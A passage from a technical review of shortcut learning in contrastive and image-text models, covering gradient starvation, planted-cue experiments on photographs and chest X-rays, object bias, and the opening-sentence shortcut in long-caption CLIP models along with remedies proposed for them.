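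Image-text training has no altered copies, but reports can record some findings more reliably than others. If a report replaces the copy in the calculation above, a finding can lower the loss by at most $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the finding in the image and its mention in the report. This limit is 0.51 for the line and 0.90 for the nodule, so with only one dimension left, encoding the nodule gives the lowest loss. But when the initial weights are small, the outputs grow at a rate proportional to the covariance between image and report, which is about seven times larger for the line (0.126 against 0.018). Training would therefore learn the line first, even though the nodule would lower the loss more.

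This calculation and the theorems apply to linear encoders and the spectral loss, and the experiments by Xue and colleagues use only images. Xue and colleagues also don't prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution. They point out that researchers still disagree about related problems, where training may favour low-rank weight matrices instead of low-norm ones. Image-text models usually have several hundred dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is a less obvious explanation for a missed nodule than slow learning.

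### Features that a model learns and later loses

Xue and colleagues obtained a different result for supervised contrastive training, which treats any two images with the same class label as a match. Their model learned the subclasses within each class early and later lost them. They trained it on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 broader groups, using only the 20 group labels. A linear probe for the 100 categories improved for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then got worse, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not fall.

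For the linear model, they prove that the subclass feature is learned early if its average value is large enough. They observe the later loss in simulations and in the CIFAR-100 experiment but don't prove it. They conjecture that simplicity bias causes the loss, since the minimum-norm solution ignores the subclasses here too.

Supervised contrastive loss directly encourages this outcome because it is lowest when all training images of a class have the same embedding. The image-report loss instead rewards the model for distinguishing every pair. Adding the image-only contrastive loss, which rewards the model for distinguishing individual images, raised accuracy on the 100 categories from 26.1% to 41.4%. The supervised result alone therefore can't explain why the late decline also occurs in radiology training.

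### Gradient starvation

A model can also stop learning a feature because the examples that contain it no longer produce much gradient. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example the model already classifies confidently hardly changes the weights. If an easy feature is enough to classify the example, the model then learns little from the rest of it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this **gradient starvation** in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

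They analyse a small network that classifies images into two classes. Every image in class 1 has a common feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also has a rare one. Neither feature ever appears in class 2, so both are perfect evidence for class 1. Training stops when the model gives every image in class 1 a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under some further assumptions about the initial weights, the probability of class 1 for an input with only the rare feature is then at most

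$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log((1-\delta)/\delta)}}$$

If training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72% when the rare feature is in 10% of the images and 52%, barely better than guessing, when it is in 1%.

The rare feature still pushes the probability in the right direction. In this noise-free model, it would rank every input correctly and have an AUC of 1, so a starved feature can be weak but still present. Longer training raises the limit, but extremely slowly. For the 10% feature to reach 95%, $\delta$ would have to fall to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

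Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on real photographs in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. The network classified altered test images perfectly but scored only 43.2% on unaltered ones. They attribute this to frequency, since brightness separated the classes in every training image while details such as whiskers were less common. But brightness was also easy in the other senses, because it varied strongly, matched the label perfectly and was visible in the raw pixels. The experiment doesn't show which of these properties mattered.

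*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that making feature 1 stronger weakens the response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens in a two-class problem when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof treats the network as so wide that it behaves like a linear function of its weights.

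The same paper proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs to discourage overconfident predictions. One test used coloured digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Colour usually agreed with the class in training and usually disagreed in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test and one with the penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The 68.4% is optimistic because the penalty's settings were chosen with access to the test data. When the digits were removed, leaving only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, which means that both had learned the misleading colour. The network with the penalty had also learned enough about shape to classify most digits correctly despite their colour, so learning colour did not have to prevent a network from learning shape.

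The contrastive loss is also a cross-entropy, so gradient starvation should matter most when the easy findings almost identify the report. In the earlier batch of 128, learning 12 yes/no findings left almost no gradient, but learning four left most of it. With most of the gradient left, starvation is a poor explanation for a missed nodule, and a difference in learning speed fits better.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

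Lim and colleagues explain learning speed with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. Its values for all pairs of training images form a matrix $K$. The eigenvectors of $K$ are patterns of outputs across the training set, and the network learns each pattern separately. For a very wide network with squared-error loss, the error on pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues fastest.

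They then work out the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training images form clusters. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles, cluster $k$ has eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the images, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue combines how frequent a feature is with how strong it is.

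Suppose the line and the nodule define two such clusters, containing 30% and 2% of the images respectively, with centres of length 1 and $\bar\sigma^2 = 0.1$. Their eigenvalues are then 0.40 and 0.12. By the time training has removed 99% of the error for the line, it has removed only about 75% of the error for the nodule.

More training doesn't make the two features' weights in the output equal. After convergence, each weight has size $\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert/\lambda_k$, which is 0.75 for the line and 0.17 for the nodule. The difference depends on the variation within clusters. If $\bar\sigma^2$ were 0.001, the weights would be 0.997 and 0.95.

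This analysis also shows a limit of spectral decoupling. As the penalty gets stronger, the relative weights of the features approach those of a network trained with squared error, which still favours the larger cluster. Lim and colleagues conclude that pushing outputs to be ever more confident is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

To apply the idea to real networks, they define the **availability** of a label as

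$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where $g$ lists the label's value for each image in a sample and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of $K$. Availability is high when the label resembles the patterns that the network learns fastest. Adding a larger patch to images of digits increased the availability of the patch. So did making a shortcut agree with the correct label more often. Availability thus responds to several meanings of "easy" at once.

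In the Waterbirds image dataset, 95% of water birds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land. The shortcut label had higher availability than the correct one, but the average difference was small, about 0.02, and Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut label by looking at the network's predictions on the test set. The result is consistent with their theory, but it doesn't show that one could use availability to find an unknown shortcut in advance.

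They also report a case where the measure failed. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network from random weights. It first learned to call every bird a land bird, since most of them were. It learned the background later, and the background's availability stayed below that of the correct label. Yet the network's test predictions were closer to the background label than to the correct one. Availability can therefore miss a shortcut that the network learns after a stronger one. Rare findings in X-rays may pose the same problem, because always answering "absent" is also usually right.

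### Removing the easy feature from the comparison

If easy features keep a model from learning others, then making the easy ones useless for matching should allow the others to appear. *Learning the Unlearned* tests this with multistage contrastive learning:

1. Train an encoder in the usual way.
2. Group the images into clusters by their embeddings. Images in the same cluster tend to share the features that the encoder has learned.
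3. Train the next encoder using only negatives from the same cluster as the image. The features already learned are now nearly constant within each comparison, so they hardly help.
4. Repeat for further stages, and join the embeddings from all stages end to end.

The main test used images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with an unrelated handwritten digit in an extra channel. After ordinary SimCLR training, a linear probe classified the digit with accuracy 0.98 but the photograph with only 0.29. After three stages, the accuracies were 0.99 and 0.87. On Trifeature, accuracy on shape rose from 0.81 to 1.00 with no loss on colour or texture.

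Some of the gain could come from the extra training or from having three encoders instead of one. A longer run with only two clusters per stage makes that less likely. The encoders from the early stages, tested individually, kept learning the digit and missing the photograph. At stage 5, accuracy on the photograph jumped and accuracy on the digit dropped. Extra training alone would more likely have improved accuracy gradually. But the delay also shows that clustering can take several stages to remove the easy feature.

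The results for image-text training are more mixed. Three further stages of training on about 12 million captioned images updated the last six blocks of the original CLIP's image encoder and left its text encoder unchanged. The test, MMVP, uses pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically despite a visible difference, such as which way a rabbit faces. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger model and from 19.3% to 24.4% for the smaller one. In the larger model, accuracy on colour and appearance rose from 40% to 80%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The category scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the fall is probably only three test items.

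The comparison doesn't include a CLIP model that received the same additional training with ordinary negatives, so some of the improvement may come from the new captions or the larger combined embedding. The evidence that easy features suppress harder ones is stronger for the artificial images than for CLIP.

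## Experiments that plant an easy feature in the data

In ordinary training data, nobody knows exactly which easy features a model could use or how much information they carry. Some researchers therefore add an easy feature to the data and leave the original content in place. They train a model on the altered data and test it on data without the added feature. If this model does worse than one trained on unaltered data, the added feature has displaced something the model would otherwise have learned or used.

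Suppose someone stamps a random six-digit number on each X-ray and types the same number at the end of its report. The images still show the heart, the nodule and the central line, and the reports still describe them. A model that learned these features alongside the number could still match unstamped X-rays with their reports, but a model that learned only the number would have to guess.

### Digits on photographs and random bits

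In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets with competing features and used them to train SimCLR encoders on images alone. The first dataset adds nine copies of a handwritten digit to each ImageNet photograph. They varied how many different handwritten digits the training set contained. With only a few different digits, many photographs share the same one, so it does little to tell them apart. As more digits were added to the set, a linear probe became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects. The digits made little difference to a network trained directly on object labels, so they hadn't hidden the objects.

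The second dataset resembles the problem of a small finding next to a large one. Each image shows two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other is between 20 and 80. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy (%) on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
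| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Accuracy on the large digit never fell below 97%. A lower temperature delayed the loss of the small digit but didn't prevent it. The encoder had failed to learn to recognise small digits. The large digit wasn't interfering during the test, because the probe was given only one digit at a time.

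Having several objects in an image was not enough to cause this failure. When all the digits were the same size, SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight of them on the canvas. This test also gave the probe a single digit, so it doesn't measure whether one embedding can record all eight at once.

The third dataset adds random bits in extra channels, as in MNIST RandBit, so the amount of added information can be set directly. SimCLR's alterations leave these channels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Fifteen bits are enough to give 32,768 images different numbers, but the actual information added was somewhat lower because some images received the same number.

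Larger batches are not a practical remedy. Each extra bit halves the number of images in a batch that share a given number, so the batch has to double to keep that count the same. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input. To reconstruct the photograph, the model has to represent it, even when the images are easy to tell apart.

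This weakness still motivates new training methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, argue that methods that maximise mutual information easily come to rely on superficial patterns such as a watermark. They propose a loss that instead requires the embedding of one view to keep everything that helps predict the other view.

### Numbers on images and in captions

Bleeker and colleagues adapted the design to image-text training. They placed six handwritten digits across the top of a photograph and added the same digits to the end of its caption. The handwriting varied, so a model had to recognise the digits rather than memorise particular shapes.

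They used Flickr30k, which has 31,000 images, and COCO, which has about 123,000. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP for five epochs and trained VSE++ from scratch for 30, using the contrastive loss for both. There were four training conditions:

- **No number:** the model trains on the original data.
- **Unique number:** every photograph has its own number, which is enough to match any pair.
- **Number on one side only:** the number appears in either the images or the captions, so it can't help with matching. A drop in performance here would suggest that the digits themselves do damage, for example by covering part of the photograph.
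- **Limited number:** each pair in a batch gets a random number from a range of about $2^n$ values. When $n$ is small, many pairs share a number and the model needs other content to tell them apart.

The main measure is the recall sum, which adds Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 in both directions and has a maximum of 600. After training with unique numbers, both models reached a perfect score on test data that also had numbers.

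Removing the numbers from the test data reduced the recall sum for VSE++ to 3.4 on Flickr30k and 0.7 on COCO, compared with 409.0 and 363.8 for models trained without numbers. VSE++ was matching no better than chance, since ranking at random would give about 3.2 and 0.6 on the standard test sets, which have 1,000 and 5,000 photographs.

CLIP kept more of its ability, but its recall sum still fell from 543.5 to 436.2 on Flickr30k and from 447.5 to 149.4 on COCO. Both scores were below CLIP's scores before fine-tuning, so training with the numbers damaged an ability the model already had. The larger drop on COCO may be partly due to longer training, since five epochs on COCO involve about four times as many photographs as five on Flickr30k. COCO's test set is also larger, so a wrong candidate is more likely to outrank the right one.

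The other conditions support the view that the drop occurred because the model used the number. When the numbers appeared only in the images or only in the captions, CLIP did as well as usual, and VSE++ did slightly worse only when they were in the captions. When the set of numbers was limited, using more bits produced a larger drop. A constant number, which carries no information, had no effect on CLIP.

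These controls don't settle whether the encoders lost the original content. Numbers on only one side don't help a model match images to text during training, so removing them from the test should make little difference. A model that relies on the numbers may match badly without them even if its image encoder still represents the objects. Bleeker and colleagues conclude that VSE++ learned only the shortcut, but they tested only retrieval. A linear probe on the image encoder would test for lost content more directly. The results on digits and random bits make a real loss of content plausible, particularly for a model trained from scratch. For CLIP, five epochs of fine-tuning might have weakened the match between image and text more than the image features.

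### Latent target decoding

If the contrastive loss doesn't make the text encoder keep the whole caption, a second loss could do so. Latent target decoding adds one in three steps:

1. Encode the caption as usual to get its vector $u$.
2. Use a small decoder to predict, from $u$, the embedding that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, gives to the same caption.
3. Penalise the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.

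The simplest version adds this penalty to the contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta\,L_{\text{recon}}$$

Here $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the penalty and $\beta$ is its weight, which Bleeker and colleagues set to 1. In another version, the training algorithm minimises the contrastive loss and adjusts the weight automatically, aimed at keeping the penalty below a chosen limit. They used whichever version and limit did best on the validation data.

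The table shows recall sums on test data that contains no numbers. It also includes implicit feature modification, the method described earlier that shifts the scores to make each match harder.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with unique numbers | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
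| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The last column comes from separate runs, whose results without either method were within about 10 points of those shown.

Latent target decoding recovered about two thirds of what VSE++ had lost on Flickr30k, but only about a fifth on COCO. For CLIP, it recovered about a quarter on both datasets. Implicit feature modification recovered just over half of CLIP's loss on Flickr30k and about a quarter on COCO.

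Latent target decoding probably did better on VSE++ because it trains the text encoder to keep the caption's content even when the number alone is enough to match the caption to its image.

The penalty affects the image encoder only indirectly, by changing what the text vector contains, which gives the image encoder more to match. The method also depends on what the separate language model represents. In radiology, if that model gave "nodule" and "no nodule" nearly the same embedding, the penalty would do little to keep the text encoder from losing the difference between them.

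On the original data, latent target decoding raised VSE++'s recall sum by 10.6 points on Flickr30k and 6.7 on COCO, and barely changed CLIP's. With planted numbers, the gains were 271 and 71 points. So Flickr30k and COCO probably contain no natural shortcut nearly as damaging as the planted one, though the method could also be less effective against natural shortcuts.

### A watermark that the reports don't mention

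An experiment on chest X-rays appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) planted watermarks in MIMIC-CXR images but left the reports unchanged. They compared a CLIP-style model with a supervised classifier that used the same image backbone.

Each of five findings had its own symbol. Of the training X-rays, 81% showed the symbols for all the findings present, 9% showed the symbols for all the findings absent, and 10% had no symbols. Each symbol therefore appeared on about 81% of the X-rays with its finding and 9% of those without it.

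The test used 234 X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection, with labels agreed by three radiologists. Palepu and Beam tested each finding on the original images, on images with its symbol added to every positive case, and on images with its symbol added to every negative case. They then fine-tuned both models on unmarked images, using 1% of CheXpert's training set, and repeated the tests. These are the mean AUCs for the models trained with watermarks:

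| Model | Original images | Symbol on positive cases | Symbol on negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Image-text, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

When the symbols were misleading, the supervised classifier ranked almost every case the wrong way round. The image-text model did better, but its AUC of 0.165 was still far below chance, so it too relied heavily on the watermark.

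The results differ from those with the six-digit numbers largely because the two cues relate differently to the task. A number identifies the pair and appears in both the photograph and the caption. A watermark symbol appears only in the image and helps with matching only because it predicts findings that the report mentions. Five symbols allow at most 32 combinations, so much of a report's content can't be predicted from them. But they predict most of what the supervised classifier has to learn, which is only five yes/no labels.

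Palepu and Beam give a similar explanation, that matching images to detailed text weakens the false associations a model can learn from binary labels. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) supports this with a theoretical analysis. In its simplified model of the data, captions reduce reliance on a misleading feature when they describe how the relevant feature varies between images, for example by describing what a particular cow looks like. Captions that contain only class labels do not have this advantage.

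Training with watermarks lowered the image-text model's AUC on the original images, without watermarks, from 0.749 to 0.686. The supervised classifier's AUC on these images hardly changed, from 0.866 to 0.872. The classifier had learned to recognise the findings but ignored the evidence for them when a watermark was present. The image-text model relied less on the watermark but seems to have lost more of its ability to recognise the findings without it. The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only 234 test images.

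The large gap after fine-tuning, between 0.648 and 0.012, is harder to interpret. The image-text model received a new classification layer, while the supervised model kept the one it had trained on watermarked images. The fine-tuning images had no watermarks, so training on them did little to reduce the old layer's reliance on watermarks. Some of the gap may therefore come from the new layer. A fairer comparison would have replaced the layer in both models.

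The image-text model's loss also matched two altered copies of each X-ray with each other, so the reports may not be the only reason it was more robust. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers more recent evidence that language helps, though in supervised rather than contrastive training. It found that adding language guidance reduced reliance on shortcuts, including hair colour in photographs of faces and the background in Waterbirds.

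### Cues that nobody planted

Words printed in web images are almost a natural version of the six-digit numbers, because captions often repeat them. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions. About 55% of the images contained text, and a third shared at least one word with their caption.

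To see how much CLIP relied on these words, Lin and colleagues erased them and filled in the gaps from the surrounding pixels. For images with text, the average cosine similarity between image and caption was 0.336. Erasing only the words that also appeared in the caption lowered it to 0.299. When they instead erased areas whose shapes and positions were copied from such words in other images, it fell only to 0.334, so the drop to 0.299 came mainly from the missing words.

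LAION-2B probably exaggerates the effect, because its creators used CLIP to remove pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. An image whose printed words matched its caption was more likely to pass this filter. Unlike the planted numbers, printed words can be part of the content, such as the title on a book cover.

Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different parts of the collection. Models trained on images whose captions repeated the words printed in them became good at reading text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. Many of these images are posters, book covers and slides, so a lack of ordinary photographs may explain some of the loss.

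A model trained with a contrastive loss can also learn shortcuts that researchers didn't anticipate. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used a contrastive loss to train a language model to recognise its own later internal states. When all the negatives came from the same text, the model could succeed by using each word's position. A second version failed because the model could recognise which document a state came from. Neither shortcut required the model to predict anything about the text that followed. The experiment used only text, but it shows that blocking one shortcut can leave another available.

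For chest X-rays, Gao and colleagues list border markers, medical devices and text in the image as possible cues. Each usually narrows down the matching report much less than a unique number would. The experiment with limited numbers suggests that weaker cues harm a model less, so the collapse of VSE++ doesn't reliably indicate how much content a real radiology model neglects.

Weak cues can still add up, especially in small batches. If the reports always recorded them correctly, 12 such cues would leave almost no gradient for learning to detect a nodule, just like the 12 yes/no findings in the earlier batch of 128. Real cues are less evenly spread and less reliably reported, so it would take more of them to have the same effect.

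## Long captions and the details models overlook

Ordinary captions can also lead a model to overlook details, even without a planted number or watermark. A web caption usually names the main object and leaves out most of the rest. A longer caption includes more details, but it tends to open with a sentence summarizing the whole image, which is often enough to match the caption to its image.

### Information imbalance

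Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, argue that models favour objects over attributes such as colour because of an **information imbalance**: an image contains far more information than its caption. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention, so it has to give most weight to the content that captions usually include. The text encoder has an easier task because almost everything in the caption is also in the image.

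A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every caption names the object and one of five attributes, chosen at random. The text encoder represents the object and each attribute as directions at right angles to one another, and weights the object and attribute in a caption equally. The image vector with the highest average cosine to these captions then gives each attribute a fifth of the object's weight, so the object accounts for 83% of the vector's squared length and each attribute for about 3%. The calculation leaves out the negatives, which would favor more weight on attributes whenever two images in a batch show the same object.

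The attributes are weak in this vector but still present, and a linear probe could find them. So information imbalance explains why a detail might contribute little to matching, but it doesn't imply that the encoder has lost the detail.

### Matching Object Attribute Distance

Earlier researchers had inferred a bias towards objects from poor results on attributes. CLIP, for example, picks the right object for 44.7% of the images in MIT-States, a set of objects in various states, but the right adjective for only 18.7%. Attributes might simply be harder, though, and the test accepts only one adjective even when several fit. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measure the bias directly with the Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD):

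$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(\text{sim}_o^+ - \text{sim}_o^-\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(\text{sim}_a^+ - \text{sim}_a^-\right)$$

Here $O$ is the set of objects and $A$ the set of attributes. $\text{sim}_o^+$ is the mean cosine between images that both show object $o$, and $\text{sim}_o^-$ is the mean cosine between images that show it and images that don't. The attribute terms are defined the same way. If sharing an object raises the mean cosine from 0.50 to 0.70, and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.54 to 0.58, MOAD is $0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$. A positive value means objects affect the similarity more than attributes do. Replacing the images with captions gives the same measure for the text encoder.

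Most of the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues tested had a positive MOAD, and those trained on larger datasets tended to be less biased. But less biased models weren't clearly more accurate on attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at attributes too. This makes sense if the embedding often contains attributes at a smaller scale, since MOAD measures how much a feature affects similarity, not whether a classifier can read it.

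Schrodi and colleagues propose that the bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it. Word frequency across the whole dataset doesn't explain the bias, since attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B's captions. To test their proposal, the researchers used artificial images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. They trained five models, each on captions that always mentioned one chosen factor and only sometimes mentioned the others. Every model became biased towards the factor that its captions always mentioned.

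In another test, the captions always named the digit, but each attribute word appeared as often in the dataset as each digit word. The image encoder's MOAD was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the size of the embedding. When every caption mentioned every attribute, MOAD fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Whether captions mention an attribute therefore explains much of the bias, but not all. The remainder could reflect the number of possible values, because knowing which of ten digits is shown rules out more wrong captions than knowing a yes/no attribute such as swelling.

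Every one of these images had a digit, a colour and a size, so the experiments couldn't show what happens to content that is rarely present, such as nodules in X-rays. A radiologist may mention nearly every nodule, which by this argument should help the model learn nodules, but most X-rays don't have one.

Schrodi and colleagues also trained CLIP models on about 9 million real web images with full, half or quarter captions. Shorter captions widened the gap between image and text embeddings, and retrieval was better with full captions than with half captions. The researchers didn't report object bias for these models, so the evidence that information imbalance causes object bias comes from the artificial images.

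### When the opening sentence is enough

Longer captions should reduce the imbalance, but Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, found that such captions also introduce a shortcut. In the common long-caption datasets, the opening sentence summarises the image and the rest add details. A caption might open with "Three giraffes are standing in a zoo enclosure." In a batch of 256 varied photographs, few others would fit that sentence, so a model that can match it to the right photograph has little left to gain from the rest of the caption.

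CLIP is particularly likely to learn this shortcut because it was trained mostly on short captions. Lavoie and colleagues first tested four models of this kind on DOCCI, a set of about 5,000 photographs with detailed captions. They kept only the first two sentences of each caption, which average 47 tokens and fit easily within the models' token limits.

The padding test added between one and five copies of "This is a photo." before the two sentences. The copies add no useful information, but they move the real content to later positions. Retrieval got worse for all four models. Even one or two copies caused a very large drop for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two Google models that replace or supplement CLIP's loss with other losses.

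In the swap test, reversing the order of the two sentences again made all four models do worse. SigLIP2's image-to-text Recall@1 fell the most, by 8.5 percentage points. For both SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of including the second sentence.

They then tested Long-CLIP, which extends CLIP's limit from 77 to 248 tokens and fine-tunes it on 1.2 million images with long captions. With the full DOCCI captions, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered text-to-image Recall@1 by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points, roughly a quarter of the model's correct matches. (The paper prints these falls with a percent sign, but it calculates differences by subtracting one percentage from another, so they are percentage points.)

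Long-CLIP's similarity scores fit the same explanation. On DOCCI, the average cosine similarity between an image and its caption fell from 0.320 with the opening sentence alone to 0.308 with the whole caption, even though the added details were correct.

### Training without the summary

Long-CLIP trains on two texts for each image, the full caption and its opening sentence. Lavoie and colleagues' method, DeBias-CLIP, keeps the full caption but replaces the opening sentence with a different text:

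1. Remove the opening sentence from the caption.
2. Pick a random number of the remaining sentences and join them in random order.
3. Move a random share of the blank padding tokens from the end of the text to the start, so that the sentences occupy later positions.

The model then has to match some texts without the summary, and useful content appears at many positions. The method adds no parameters.

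Most of the improvement on long captions came from removing the summary. Training Long-CLIP for three epochs instead of one raised text-to-image Recall@1 on DOCCI from 71.4% to 75.2%. Removing the summary raised it to 80.9%, and adding sampling and padding lowered it slightly, to 79.7%. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 similar street scenes, Recall@1 rose from 79.5% to 82.7% with the longer training, to 92.6% without the summary, and to 93.0% with sampling and padding. Sampling and padding helped more on short captions, raising Recall@1 on COCO from 42.2% to 43.0%.

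Removing the summary also made the replacement text much longer than the single sentence Long-CLIP would have used, so some of the gain may come from training on more detail. A cleaner comparison uses SmartCLIP, which cuts each caption off after a random number of sentences. Starting from the second sentence instead of the first raised its Recall@1 by 1.7 points on DOCCI and 2.7 on Urban1k. The summary still seems to matter, but the effect is smaller.

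DeBias-CLIP also depends less on sentence order. For the model size in the earlier tests, swapping the first and fourth sentences cost 3.5 points instead of 9.7. The table shows the falls in text-to-image Recall@1 on DOCCI, in percentage points, for a larger version of each model:

| Model | First and fourth sentences swapped | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| TULIP | 7.3 | 16.1 |
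| SmartCLIP | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 2.0 | 12.1 |

TULIP still has the problem even though it encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, so changing the position encoding was not enough to remove it. Averaging the text encoder's outputs over all tokens didn't help either. When Lavoie and colleagues applied their own method to SigLIP and SigLIP2, the swap still lowered their scores by 6.1 and 6.5 points, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't fully undo a bias from the original training.

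Standard tests can fail to reveal this weakness because their captions also open with a summary, so a model can score well while making little use of the later sentences.

### Three explanations for the same fall

A fall in retrieval after one of these changes could have three causes:

- The text encoder gives too little weight to content that comes late in the text.
- The opening sentence contains much of the useful information, so even an ideal model would do worse without it.
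- The image encoder hasn't learned the details, so there is nothing in the image vector for the later sentences to match.

Padding and swapping mainly test the text encoder. They leave the image vectors unchanged and remove nothing from the caption, so the drop in performance must start with a change in the text vector. Some of the drop may occur because the sentences make less sense out of order. A poor image encoder can also make the drop larger, because if the image vector contains only what the summary describes, weakening the summary in the text vector hurts performance more.

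The effect of removing the opening sentence is harder to interpret. Removal moves the remaining details to earlier positions, which should help a model whose only problem is position. But Long-CLIP did much worse than after the swap, so the lost information matters. DeBias-CLIP still lost 12.1 points in the larger version, and nobody knows how much of that an ideal model would also lose. The 6-point difference between the two models is therefore better evidence of a fault in Long-CLIP than its full drop of 18.3 points.

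Lavoie and colleagues looked at position and content separately by measuring how strongly the text encoder's final output attends to each token. When they moved the summary to fourth place, DeBias-CLIP still gave the earliest tokens more attention, but the summary received extra attention there too. So both position and content seem to matter, although attention weights don't directly measure how much a token changes the output.

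None of these tests shows whether the image encoder captures the details. DeBias-CLIP's better retrieval could come from either encoder, since fine-tuning can change both. There is some evidence that the text encoder changed. Lavoie and colleagues tested DeBias-CLIP's text encoder in an image generator, without CLIP's image encoder, and the generated images were slightly closer to the originals than those made with Long-CLIP's text encoder (0.528 against 0.515 on a similarity score).

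Work on attributes also suggests that some failures come from the text prompts. Schrodi and colleagues replaced the usual prompt for each attribute with an average over prompts that combined the attribute with different objects. On a set of shoe photographs, this raised CLIP's attribute accuracy from 15.9% to 21.8% and SigLIP's from 27.1% to 35.4%. The image vectors were the same, so they must have contained information that the usual prompts did not capture.

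### Matching sentences and phrases separately

Another approach is to give the details their own part in the loss. SuperCLIP does this by having the image encoder predict the caption's individual words. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *β-CLIP*, instead match the image with texts of different lengths:

1. Split each long caption into sentences and short phrases. The largest version uses 36 texts for each image: the full caption, five sentences and 30 phrases.
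2. For each text, combine the vectors of the image's patches, giving more weight to the patches that fit the text.
3. Compare each of these image vectors with every text in the batch. The text used to make the vector gets match label 1, other texts about the same image get a value $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and texts about other images get 0.
4. Add the ordinary contrastive loss for the whole image and the full caption.

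The main version scales the labels for each image vector to sum to 1. With 36 texts and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact text gets $1/(1 + 35 \times 0.5) \approx 5\%$ of the total, and the rest goes to other texts about the same image. A second version makes a separate yes/no prediction for every pair. Both versions use the ordinary image and text encoders at test time, without the extra layer from step 2.

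Zohra and colleagues tested fine details with FG-OVD, which asks a model to choose the right description of an image region from eleven candidates. Random guessing would give 9.1%. The table shows accuracy on the hardest part of FG-OVD and Recall@1 on two retrieval tests, all in percent:

| Model | FG-OVD, hard | Urban1k, text to image | COCO, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
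| Long-CLIP | 9.2 | 79.5 | 57.6 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on long captions | 22.0 | 88.6 | not reported |
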